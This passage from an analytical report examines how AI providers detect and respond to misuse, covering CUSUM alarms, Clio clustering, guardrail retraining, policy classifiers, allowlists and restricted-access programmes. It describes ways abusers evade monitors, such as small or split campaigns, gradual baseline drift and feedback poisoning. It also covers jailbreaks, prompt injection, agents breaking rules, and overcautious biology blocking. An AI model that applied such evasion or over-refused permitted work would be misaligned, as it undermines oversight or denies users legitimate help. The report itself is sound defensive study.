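Here *x* is the day's count of flags, 20 is the normal count, and 5 allows for ordinary variation. *S* grows on days with more than 25 flags and shrinks on days with fewer, but it never falls below zero, so a quiet month can't offset the flags from a later campaign. The system raises an alarm when *S* reaches 50. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum.

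The table follows two invented campaigns for five days. One adds an average of 15 flags a day and the other adds 4.

| Day | Flags with the larger campaign | *S* | Flags with the smaller campaign | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 8 | 27 | 2 |
| 2 | 38 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 3 | 31 | 27 | 26 | 1 |
| 4 | 37 | 39 | 22 | 0 |
| 5 | 36 | 50 (alarm) | 24 | 0 |

The larger campaign adds about 10 flags a day to the sum after the allowance is subtracted, so it triggers the alarm after about five days. An alarm that required 50 flags in a single day would probably miss it for weeks. The smaller campaign raises the average to 24 flags a day, which is still below 25, so the sum keeps returning to zero. If flags occur independently at random, a chance run of busy days would trigger the alarm after about three years on average. The campaign would have produced more than 4,000 flags by then.

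Reducing the allowance from 5 to 2 would expose the smaller campaign in about 25 days. But the method can't distinguish a campaign from ordinary growth. If the service gained customers and the normal count rose from 20 to 23, the lower allowance would cause an alarm after about 50 days without any new abuse. Updating the normal count regularly would help, but a patient abuser could then raise that count gradually, as with an agent's budget.

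The running sum also counts only what the classifier flags, so a new kind of fraud that produces no flags leaves *S* at zero however large it becomes. A provider could instead track the size of each Clio cluster, which doesn't depend on a classifier. But Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster might double between Monday and Tuesday only because the algorithm drew its boundaries differently. The provider could make the counts comparable by keeping Monday's clusters and assigning Tuesday's conversations to them, but that would force any new kind of misuse into an old cluster.

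### What discovery still depends on

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can find "unknown unknowns", meaning risks that the provider didn't know to look for. Analysts don't have to list harms in advance, but someone still has to choose what information Clio extracts from each conversation, and that choice affects what it can find. If Clio groups conversations by requested task and someone splits a surveillance system into web-development jobs, those conversations will probably end up in the web-development clusters, which held over 10% of all conversations in the 2024 study, more than any other category. Grouping by prompt style might separate the surveillance project from the rest, but someone would have to think of trying it.

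The wording of the questions also affects the results. Anthropic found that if a question asks what went wrong in a conversation, Claude will name a problem even when there wasn't one. Its labels can also make a conversation sound worse than it was, for example by turning legal guidance into "uncredentialed legal advice". This is partly deliberate, because Clio's instructions favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic removed one question's results from the Oxford study because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. Outside researchers can't read the conversations to catch such errors, but authorised safety staff can, so a misleading label is more likely to waste their time than to get an innocent user banned.

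Clio groups similar conversations by comparing short summaries of them, so details missing from a summary can't affect the grouping. A two-sentence summary about software for steering a small aircraft could fit either a student's hobby project or part of a weapon. Clio also assigns each conversation to only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If someone asks for a recipe and then for help with a fraud, Clio may therefore put the conversation in a cooking cluster.

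Clio can miss small campaigns, even when it has no formal minimum size. If it samples 5% of a service's conversations, a campaign of 200 conversations a day contributes about ten. If clusters average 100 conversations, those ten could easily be a minority in a cluster about something else, and the model that writes the titles is instructed to describe most of the cluster rather than one or two members. Tamkin and colleagues kept their values of *k* secret because an abuser could use them to estimate how large a campaign could grow without forming its own cluster. They also acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single instance of extreme misuse. It also can't find misuse in conversations it never receives, such as those of trusted organisations with zero data retention, which Anthropic excludes.

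Finally, an analyst has to recognise a suspicious cluster. The spam network stood out because its accounts did almost nothing except ask for keywords, and the staff knew how spammers work. But the fake dating profiles could have ended up in a cluster whose title would suit a legitimate companion app. Self-assessment could help rank such clusters for review, but it would add Claude's assumptions about harm to the analyst's.

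The published tests measure how well Clio sorts conversations and how well Claude summarises them, but not how often analysts recognise a new threat. A provider could measure that by having one team plant invented misuse campaigns of different kinds and sizes in a copy of the traffic, without telling the analysts what to expect. If the analysts found nine of ten campaigns with 1,000 conversations but only one of ten with 50, the provider would know roughly how large a new kind of misuse must become before analysts notice it. The test would be limited to misuse the first team could imagine, but that could include kinds the analysts had not thought of.

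## How fast can a guardrail be changed once a new threat is known?

Even after a new kind of misuse is recognised, it continues until somebody changes the guardrail. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed timings for such changes. It describes a largely automated system that has updated a commercial guardrail since April 2026. The guardrail belongs to Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that employs some of the researchers.

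### One threat from flag to fix

One of the new threats was help with gambling. Sangfor learns of such gaps mainly from customers, for example when a bank notices gambling requests that the guardrail let through. The guardrail had never been trained on gambling, and it caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones.

Staff first decide whether a report shows a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. If the harm is new, they write a description of it and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. A provider whose written policy didn't cover the conduct would also have to add a clause at this point and investigate the accounts involved.

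Language models then take five hours to write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. The harmless ones cover the same subject, such as requests for material that discourages gambling, so the guardrail doesn't learn to block every mention of poker. Checking the examples takes three hours and retraining takes six. The whole process takes about 16 hours.

The new version can be deployed if its F1 score is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on each earlier threat. A version that narrowly fails gets about eight more hours of training. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new examples and tries again. If the second attempt also fails, a person takes over.

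The updated guardrail caught 99% of harmful gambling requests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on a similar update. Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats needed updates, and the system handled 14. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages.

These are the vendor's own figures, and they make the process look somewhat faster than it is because the 16 hours exclude the time before anyone noticed the threat and any review before release. The guardrail is also small and judges only single requests or exchanges, so the method doesn't yet help against projects split over many sessions.

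After releasing an updated guardrail, a provider that still holds recent conversations can run it on those conversations to find accounts to ban and victims to warn.

### How much misuse gets through first

Suppose a new kind of misuse produces 15 harmful exchanges a day. The provider takes 5 days to detect it, 2 to prepare a fix and 1 to deploy the fix. The number of harmful exchanges before the fix takes effect is

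15 × (5 + 2 + 1) = 120.

| | Days to detect | Days to fix | Days to deploy | Harmful exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 2 | 1 | 120 |
| Faster fix | 5 | 1 | 1 | 105 |
| Faster detection | 2 | 2 | 1 | 75 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 60 |

In this example, automating the fix, as Sangfor did, prevents 15 exchanges, while detecting the misuse three days sooner prevents 45. But Sangfor's system, which looks for groups of conversations unlike anything in its training data, alerts staff only once a group reaches 30. At 15 exchanges a day, that takes at least two days, even if the system detects every one.

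Speed matters much more if the misuse is spreading. If a jailbreak circulated online and led to 15 harmful exchanges on the first day, with the number doubling daily, there would be 465 in total after five days and 3,825 after eight. Saving one day at any stage would roughly halve the total.

Whether 120 harmful exchanges are tolerable depends on how much harm each one can do. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rapid Response* that quick updates suit harms that require a long series of exchanges, but may be inadequate on their own if a single reply can directly cause serious harm.

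Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that allows itself one month to respond to a new risk. In one of their simulations, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards, and the developer keeps the risk low by restricting access to the assistant. A month may be quick enough when a novice needs many weeks to build a weapon, but it would be far too slow to stop a fraud that takes an afternoon.

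### Retraining on a handful of cases

Peng and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, tested how well a classifier could adapt after seeing one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each strategy, aimed at different harmful goals, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these variations and on ordinary conversations. Averaged over three chatbots, the attacks' success rate fell by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for altered versions of them.

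Without the variations, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two test sets, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier trained on the full number of variations. Text-matching patterns written by a language model worked well against the original strategies but much less well against the altered ones. Retraining the classifier barely increased refusals of harmless requests, though this may be partly because the harmless training and test conversations came from the same public collection.

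The experiment assumed that a provider could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, so it left out the slowest stage in the example above. The fix was also incomplete. If 6.4% of the 15 daily exchanges still got through, that would be about one a day, or about 120 more over four months.

Later systems are designed to detect new attacks automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) treats unusual prompts as possible attacks and retrains on them. In the paper's own tests, it needed a median of two training steps to reach its best performance against a new attack. But Ming and colleagues found that it never adapted to two new kinds of misinformation, because their wording did not look unusual.

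*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied how quickly a detector goes out of date, using jailbreaks and ordinary requests from 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but this rose to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own labels cut the overall miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and retraining on human labels did no better.

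This worked because jailbreaks changed gradually that year. Piet and colleagues expect it to fail against a completely new technique, so they added a separate monitor that tests whether a suspicious prompt also makes a model answer other harmful requests. The monitor missed more of the familiar jailbreaks than the detector did, but it caught some unfamiliar ones that the detector missed.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead searches for new research on jailbreaks at regular intervals, such as weekly or monthly, and adds what it finds to its store of known attacks without human help. This should help against published attacks, but not against a technique that a criminal group keeps secret.

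### Changing the written policy

A provider can respond faster if its classifier reads the policy each time it classifies a text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models of this kind. An operator who discovers a new form of misuse can add a clause to the policy without first collecting thousands of examples. If writing, testing and releasing the clause took one day instead of three, the 120 harmful exchanges would fall to 90.

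OpenAI uses a similar internal model called Safety Reasoner. When it launches a new model, OpenAI often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it after learning about the risks in real use. The safety reasoning that allows this flexibility takes a lot of computation, up to 16% of the total in some recent launches. To reduce that share, OpenAI can make Safety Reasoner the second stage of a cascade, as in its biology monitor.

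These models are not especially accurate. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model succeeded on a text only if it judged it correctly under several policies at once. The two public models succeeded on 46.3% and 43.6% of texts, GPT-5 on 43.2% and Safety Reasoner on 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these figures. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right for only 47% of texts.

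OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that follows a written policy in its prompt. Adding a clause to the prompt is therefore most useful as a temporary measure while the provider trains a dedicated classifier. The provider also needs to test the new clause, because Martin and Roger found that a heavily trained classifier may keep applying its original criterion after the prompt changes.

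### Systems that write their own rules

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks an AI agent's actions before they run. Fixed rules handle the cases they match, and a language model judges the rest. When the model finds a danger with a recognisable signature, such as a command that erases a whole disk, the system writes a new rule, so the next case with that signature doesn't need the model.

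Some dangers have no such signature. An agent might use the same command to read a stored password whether it is fixing a fault or stealing the password. For these cases, the system saves the model's earlier judgements and shows the model the most similar ones when it judges a new action.

Yang wrote an extra set of rules by hand to find out what rules could achieve, and tested it on 189 actions he had kept separate. The table gives the percentage of actions judged correctly in six of the eight categories and overall.

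| Type of action | Original rules | With extra rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud permissions and secrets | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Outgoing network traffic | 52 | 65 | 83 |
| Automated software building | 36 | 48 | 96 |
| Installing software packages | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| System monitoring | 59 | 59 | 78 |
| Databases | 29 | 29 | 86 |
| All eight categories | 48 | 56 | 85 |

The extra rules made no difference to packages, monitoring or databases. Yang concludes that no number of rules can decide threats that depend on intent. The experiment doesn't establish this. His table also classes network traffic and software building as dependent on intent, and both improved by 12 or 13 points. He wrote the extra rules for cloud systems and software building, so they may have had little to do with databases. The categories are also small, averaging about 24 actions each.

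The underlying argument is sound when a harmful action and a harmless one are identical. But a language model given only the action can't distinguish them either. It needs other information, such as the task the user gave the agent.

Yang also simulated the system's learning by replaying 45,000 actions. The share that needed the language model fell from 50% to 44%, and accuracy on the cases that rules couldn't decide rose from 71% to 80%. The simulation reused judgements from the earlier tests, so it doesn't show how the system would perform against people who changed their behaviour in response.

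### How updates can make a guardrail worse

A system that learns from its own decisions can treat its mistakes as correct examples. When Yang's system saved all of the model's judgements, accuracy on intent-dependent actions rose only from 70% to 72%, and in the monitoring category it fell from 81% to 78%. When the system saved only judgements that two models agreed on, about 97% of the saved judgements were correct, up from 70%, and overall accuracy on these actions rose to 84%.

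Abusers could also corrupt the feedback by sending examples they expect the system to mislabel. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so their good results from self-labelling don't apply to this kind of attack. Sangfor keeps human confirmation at the start of each update partly to make its system hard to poison, which seems worth the two hours of staff time.

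Updates can also fit the last attack too closely. Yang's original rules were 95% accurate in a test similar to the cases they were designed for, but only 48% accurate in the test with unfamiliar actions. Developers can check for this by testing each update on attack variants left out of its training. Ming and colleagues used attacks published by other researchers to test their updates for three kinds of disguised request. The final guardrail had F1 scores between 92 and 97, so the updates seem to work beyond the particular examples used in training.

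Repeated updates may make a guardrail block more and more harmless requests. Before one of its updates, Sangfor's guardrail treated almost any request in an unfamiliar style as an attack and flagged 67% of the harmless ones. Training it on harmless requests in the same style cut that rate to 1.7% without reducing detection of attacks.

Small increases in wrongly blocked conversations can add up over many updates, even though each update might easily pass its own test. If each of 14 updates wrongly blocked another 0.05% of harmless conversations, with no overlap, the total would be 0.7%, or about 70,000 conversations a day on a service that handles 10 million.

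Detection of older threats could decline in the same way. Sangfor's release test compares each version with the one before, so a score could fall by 5 points in each of four updates, or 20 points in all, without any version failing the test. This hasn't happened in the published results, probably because Sangfor retrains each version on the examples it kept from all earlier threats. Also comparing each version with a fixed baseline would still be a sensible precaution.

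### Sharing warnings between companies

A company can detect a threat sooner if someone else has already found it. Anthropic compares its own records with industry reports and open-source code, and monitors social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums.

Sharing warnings is valuable because abusers often move to another company when one blocks them. In the starting case above, the first company detects the misuse on day 5 and blocks it on day 8. If it warned a second company on day 5, that company would have three days to prepare and deploy its own fix before the abusers arrived. Without a warning, it could face another 120 harmful exchanges.

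Stopping abusers as they move requires a private warning within days. Public reports usually come too late. Some of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report may have been up to ten months old.

The contents of the warning matter too. Payment details and account identifiers are useful immediately, but abusers can replace them. An example of the attack may be more useful, since Peng and colleagues needed only one example of each attack strategy to retrain a classifier. But an example taken from a real conversation can contain personal information, and any example that leaked could teach others the method.

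Shared warnings can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly identifies a security researcher as a criminal, the researcher could lose access to several services at once. A company that receives a warning should therefore look for evidence in its own records before it bans anyone.

### Preparing for misuse that no developer stops

Sharing warnings doesn't stop developers from releasing models without safeguards, or people from downloading a model and removing its safeguards. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expect such gaps to grow as AI becomes cheaper to develop. They cite an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

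They argue that society should also reduce the harm that people can do with AI once it is available, which they call adaptation. Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its staff's contact details. It can make the emails less likely to work by training staff to recognise them and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. It can also limit the damage of a theft by keeping some false documents among the real ones.

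Measures like these can prevent more harm than a faster guardrail. Suppose each of the 120 harmful exchanges produces one such email and 5% of the emails succeed, causing six break-ins. Detecting the misuse in two days instead of five would cut the emails to 75 and the expected break-ins to just under four. Staff training that lowered the success rate to 2% would cut the expected break-ins to between two and three, even if detection still took five days. The training would also work against emails written by people or by another company's model.

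Adaptation can also preserve good uses of AI. A filter that blocks questions about viruses may hinder students and doctors as well as terrorists, but better defences against disease don't require limits on what a model can discuss.

The main objections are that adaptation can be slow and that much of the burden falls on potential victims. A bank can train its staff to spot fraudulent emails, but a pensioner has no comparable support. Many adaptive measures also depend on foreseeing the threat, just as guardrails do. For example, training people to spot fraudulent emails won't help them recognise a faked phone call from a relative.

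Other measures depend much less on foresight. Bernardi and colleagues suggest building spare capacity into critical infrastructure and planning for rapid repair. A hospital's backup generator works whether the power failed because of an AI-assisted attack or a storm.

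## When is a hard limit the better choice?

A hard limit can work even if nobody foresaw the cause of the trouble. If an agent that pays a company's bills can send money only to 40 approved suppliers, it can't pay a fraudster's account, whatever trick the fraudster uses. A soft guardrail would have to recognise the trick, which could be a forged invoice, an instruction hidden in a web page or something that nobody has described yet.

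### Limits that don't need to recognise an attack

The list of 40 suppliers is an allowlist, which permits only the actions it includes. If it omits a legitimate supplier, it blocks an honest payment. A misuse classifier permits everything except what it flags as harmful, so a gap in its training lets an attack through.

Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its current task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers share code and track bugs. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but it couldn't access anything else in the developer's account.

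Isolation puts a barrier between an agent and the systems it could damage. For example, ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, applies its rules to the messages that the browser exchanges with websites, which show what the agent is doing more clearly than clicks and keystrokes do. Rules about clicks and keystrokes make little sense, because the same click can open a photograph or empty a bank account.

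A developer can also withhold a capability altogether, so that people without access to the model can't talk it into misbehaving. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic at first said its top-tier Mythos model was too risky to make public because it could outperform people at some hacking tasks.

Hard limits can still fail. Anthropic's models broke into real systems after a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and a few contractors got access to Mythos Preview with a key they weren't meant to have. But both failures came from how people had set up the systems, and engineers can inspect a setup without predicting what an attacker will type.

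### What simple rules can enforce

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, an April 2026 study from Carnegie Mellon University, measured how much such limits, which it calls symbolic guardrails, could do for AI agents. The researchers first searched 80 published tests of agents' security and safety for rules precise enough for a program to check. They found that 49 tests gave the agent no safety rules, and 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven contained rules that someone could verify.

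The researchers chose two of the seven, one for an airline booking agent and one for an in-car voice assistant, and treated each sentence of the written policies as a possible rule. They also wanted a medical example, but the test they picked, for an assistant that handles patient records, had no safety policy, so they had a language model write 50 rules for it. An automated hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms and works back to rules, produced 5,138 more, and the researchers cut these to 38 by sampling, merging and removing duplicates.

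They then discarded sentences that weren't rules for the agent and judged which of the remaining rules a program could enforce. The last three columns of the table show how GPT-5 performed as the agent.

| Agent | Rules considered | Enforceable by a program | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline booking | 51 | 42 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
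| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

A program could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93. For example, the software can compare the user's identity with the name on a ticket before cancelling it, or ask for a confirmation that the model can't skip.

The other 33 rules covered areas such as tone, invented facts and judgement. One told the airline agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. The researchers suggest that a program could instead check for the exact word "compensation", but then a customer who asked the airline to "pay for my hotel" would get nothing.

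The agents had the rules in their instructions throughout. GPT-4o, an older model, still broke them in 52% of the airline tasks. When simulated users tried to make the medical assistant break a rule, GPT-5 broke one in 62% of 50 tasks.

Violations fell to zero with the guardrails on because the researchers counted only violations of the rules that their software enforced. The count excludes 33 rules that no program could check and another ten medical rules, on matters such as dosage units, that the researchers couldn't write without a clinician's knowledge.

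The effect on usefulness is more informative. Completion rates rose for all three agents, although the airline gain was one task out of 50. The other two gains were too large to put down to chance. The researchers attribute the gains to the error message that follows a rejected action, which states the broken rule and lets the agent try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. These results are good evidence that hard limits needn't make an agent with a fixed job less useful. However, the test designers chose the tasks in advance, so they can't show what happens when a customer makes a legitimate request that nobody anticipated.

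### Who bears an allowlist's mistakes

An allowlist also depends on a guess, but about legitimate uses rather than threats. If nobody foresaw a burst pipe on a Sunday, the payment agent will refuse to pay an emergency plumber. Such refusals harm honest people with unusual needs. The harm may be small if a manager can approve the plumber within minutes, but then the safeguard depends partly on the manager's judgement, and a fraudster will try to deceive the manager instead.

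Hard limits are harder to apply to open-ended conversation because nobody can list the permitted meanings. In the Carnegie Mellon review, none of the 55 tests of general-purpose agents had verifiable rules that applied across all tasks. Only five tests had such rules, and all five were for agents with a narrow job. Clear rules can be hard to write even for a narrow job. In one test of an agent for sales staff, the designers expected the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer was "qualified", but to answer an almost identical question in another task. A company could restrict a chatbot to prewritten replies, but few people would then use it to learn chemistry or draft a letter.

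An agent can also do harm with a tool it is allowed to use. The GitLab agent, confined to one comment box, could still post a password there. A rule requiring approval for refunds above $50 would stop one large fraudulent refund, but a fraudster who obtained 100 refunds of $49 would collect $4,900. A daily cap of $500 on total refunds would limit the fraudster to $490 a day. The cap would not detect the fraud, however, and a classifier that flagged several similar refunds might stop it sooner.

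### Agents without fixed boundaries

Proofs in computer security assume that certain components, called the trusted computing base, always behave as specified. One example is a processor feature that stops the machine from running stored data as a program. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that in an AI agent this base often includes the language model, which can respond differently to the same prompt. If the model correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can search for the other 1%. The researchers think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a component.

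Moving the rule outside the model avoids this problem, but someone still has to write the rule. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, whereas an agent gets its task from an instruction, and the next instruction can change it. If the developer in the GitLab example now asks for a summary of issue 745, the agent needs permission to read but no longer needs permission to write. The system could wipe the agent's memory before setting new permissions, which is secure but loses useful context. If it keeps the memory, text from an untrusted page might influence the new permissions.

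Agents also need to follow some instructions they find while working. An agent summarising issue 745 might learn that the issue depends on another and read that one too. The developer would probably be grateful, but a malicious page can redirect an agent in the same way. A rule confining the agent to issue 745 would prevent the useful reading as well as the malicious redirection.

These objections apply much more to a general assistant than to an airline agent, whose tools and tasks hardly change. Two experimental designs, CaMeL and FIDES, are meant to extend hard limits to more varied work. The agent first writes its plan as code, which standard security methods can then analyse. This requires tools that have clearly defined effects, so it suits an agent that calls a "cancel ticket" function better than one that moves a mouse.

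### Restricted access to cyber features

Providers can also restrict who may use a capability. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but limited Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities, but requests for code that exploits them, or for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), go to Anthropic's less capable Opus models.

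The list of approved Mythos users is a hard limit. But Fable users have access to the same underlying model, and only classifiers block its restricted abilities, so a good enough jailbreak could unlock them. Withholding the model entirely would remove that weakness, but the public would lose its help with everything else.

As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access, all of which forbid extortion and the mass destruction of data. Individuals who prove their identity can apply for the lowest level, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware. The middle level covers penetration testing and building attack tools. It is open only to organisations, which can have up to 75 users each and must supply evidence such as professional accreditation or a redacted test report. The highest level, for testing systems such as power grids, allows 25 users,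 and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

An approved account is worth more to a thief because it faces fewer restrictions. Anthropic therefore requires members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, so someone like the activist who spent a month using stolen keys would have to keep stealing new ones. Anthropic also keeps most members' data so that it can monitor them for misuse even after vetting them.

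Like an allowlist, the programme can exclude legitimate users. An independent penetration tester can't apply for the middle level as an individual. A small testing firm without the recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers, which rules out a capable newcomer. Anthropic also admits that approved users may still have permitted work blocked, and that reviews for the middle level are taking longer than its two-week target.

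Security professionals disagree with Anthropic more about who should bear the inconvenience than about the danger. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a complaint by someone who ran into the company's new cyber guardrails in April, argues that AI agents greatly speed up professionals' research and test attacks. Escape, which sells automated attack testing and has joined the programme, says that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses faster than people can review them. Escape has a commercial interest in saying so, and its argument supports access for verified defenders rather than for everyone. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which AppSec Santa (2026) dates to April.

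### Restricted access to biology

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries and sent them to Opus 5, a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and that misuse could be catastrophic. Under the threshold rule, blocking nearly a whole subject is justified if missing a weapons request would do enough harm. The classifier then works much like a hard limit, except that someone might still get past it by disguising the subject of a query.

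Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. An anonymous biologist had a more serious complaint, warning in a guest post, Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, that if governments required the same restrictions of every new model, people couldn't ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework, and the search for new treatments would suffer.

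Anthropic loosened the restrictions in August, and in its own tests biology queries triggered the switch to Opus 5 about 85% less often. This largely addresses the complaint about health and coursework but not the one about research. Fable still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate.

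Researchers therefore depend on access programmes. By September, Anthropic had enrolled its first life scientists in a programme developed with the US government. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects while still blocking help with weapons. The programme accepts only institutions that have service agreements with the company, so a doctoral student elsewhere can't join alone.

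Vetting can also admit the wrong people, especially if it relies on what applicants say about themselves. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, the chikungunya grant application described its researchers as civilians, although Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute.

### A biology query and a payment

Four considerations help in choosing between a hard limit and a soft guardrail. The table applies them to a user asking a general chatbot about a virus and to an agent paying an invoice.

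| | Favours a hard limit | Favours a soft guardrail | Biology query | Agent's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the worst harm | Catastrophic | Minor | Possibly catastrophic | Up to the money available |
| Reversibility | Permanent | Easily undone | Nobody can take back an answer | The bank may recover some money |
| Listing the permitted uses | Easy | Impractical | Impractical | Easy, by supplier and amount |
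| Cost of a wrong refusal | A short delay | Serious | Trivial for some, serious for a doctor | Usually a short delay |

The payment is the easier case. Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments a month, 20 of them to new suppliers, and a manager needs ten minutes to check each new supplier. The allowlist then takes about 40 hours of the manager's time a year. Suppose also that fraudsters try 20 times a year to steal $30,000, and that a classifier stops 95% of the attempts. Without the allowlist, one attempt a year would succeed on average, so the allowlist is worthwhile unless the manager's time costs more than $750 an hour. This assumes that the manager is never fooled, but even a manager who missed one fake supplier in five would prevent most of the loss. The company should keep the classifier as well, to catch false invoices in the names of approved suppliers.

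For the biology query, the severity and permanence of the harm favour a hard limit, but no list could cover everything that patients, students and doctors might legitimately ask. A provider can reduce this conflict by sending doubtful questions to a weaker model instead of refusing them, so that a student wrongly suspected of misuse still gets an answer. Anthropic estimated that weaker models gave only limited help to the researcher who asked them about adapting bird flu to mammals.

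That arrangement still depends on a classifier to spot the doubtful questions. If one missed question could contribute to mass deaths, it is safer to give the public only a model that lacks the dangerous ability and keep the stronger one for vetted users. Most people asking about symptoms or coursework would lose little, but biologists would lose much more. A provider should therefore have an access programme that can admit biologists quickly, including those from small or unfamiliar institutions, before it withholds the stronger model.
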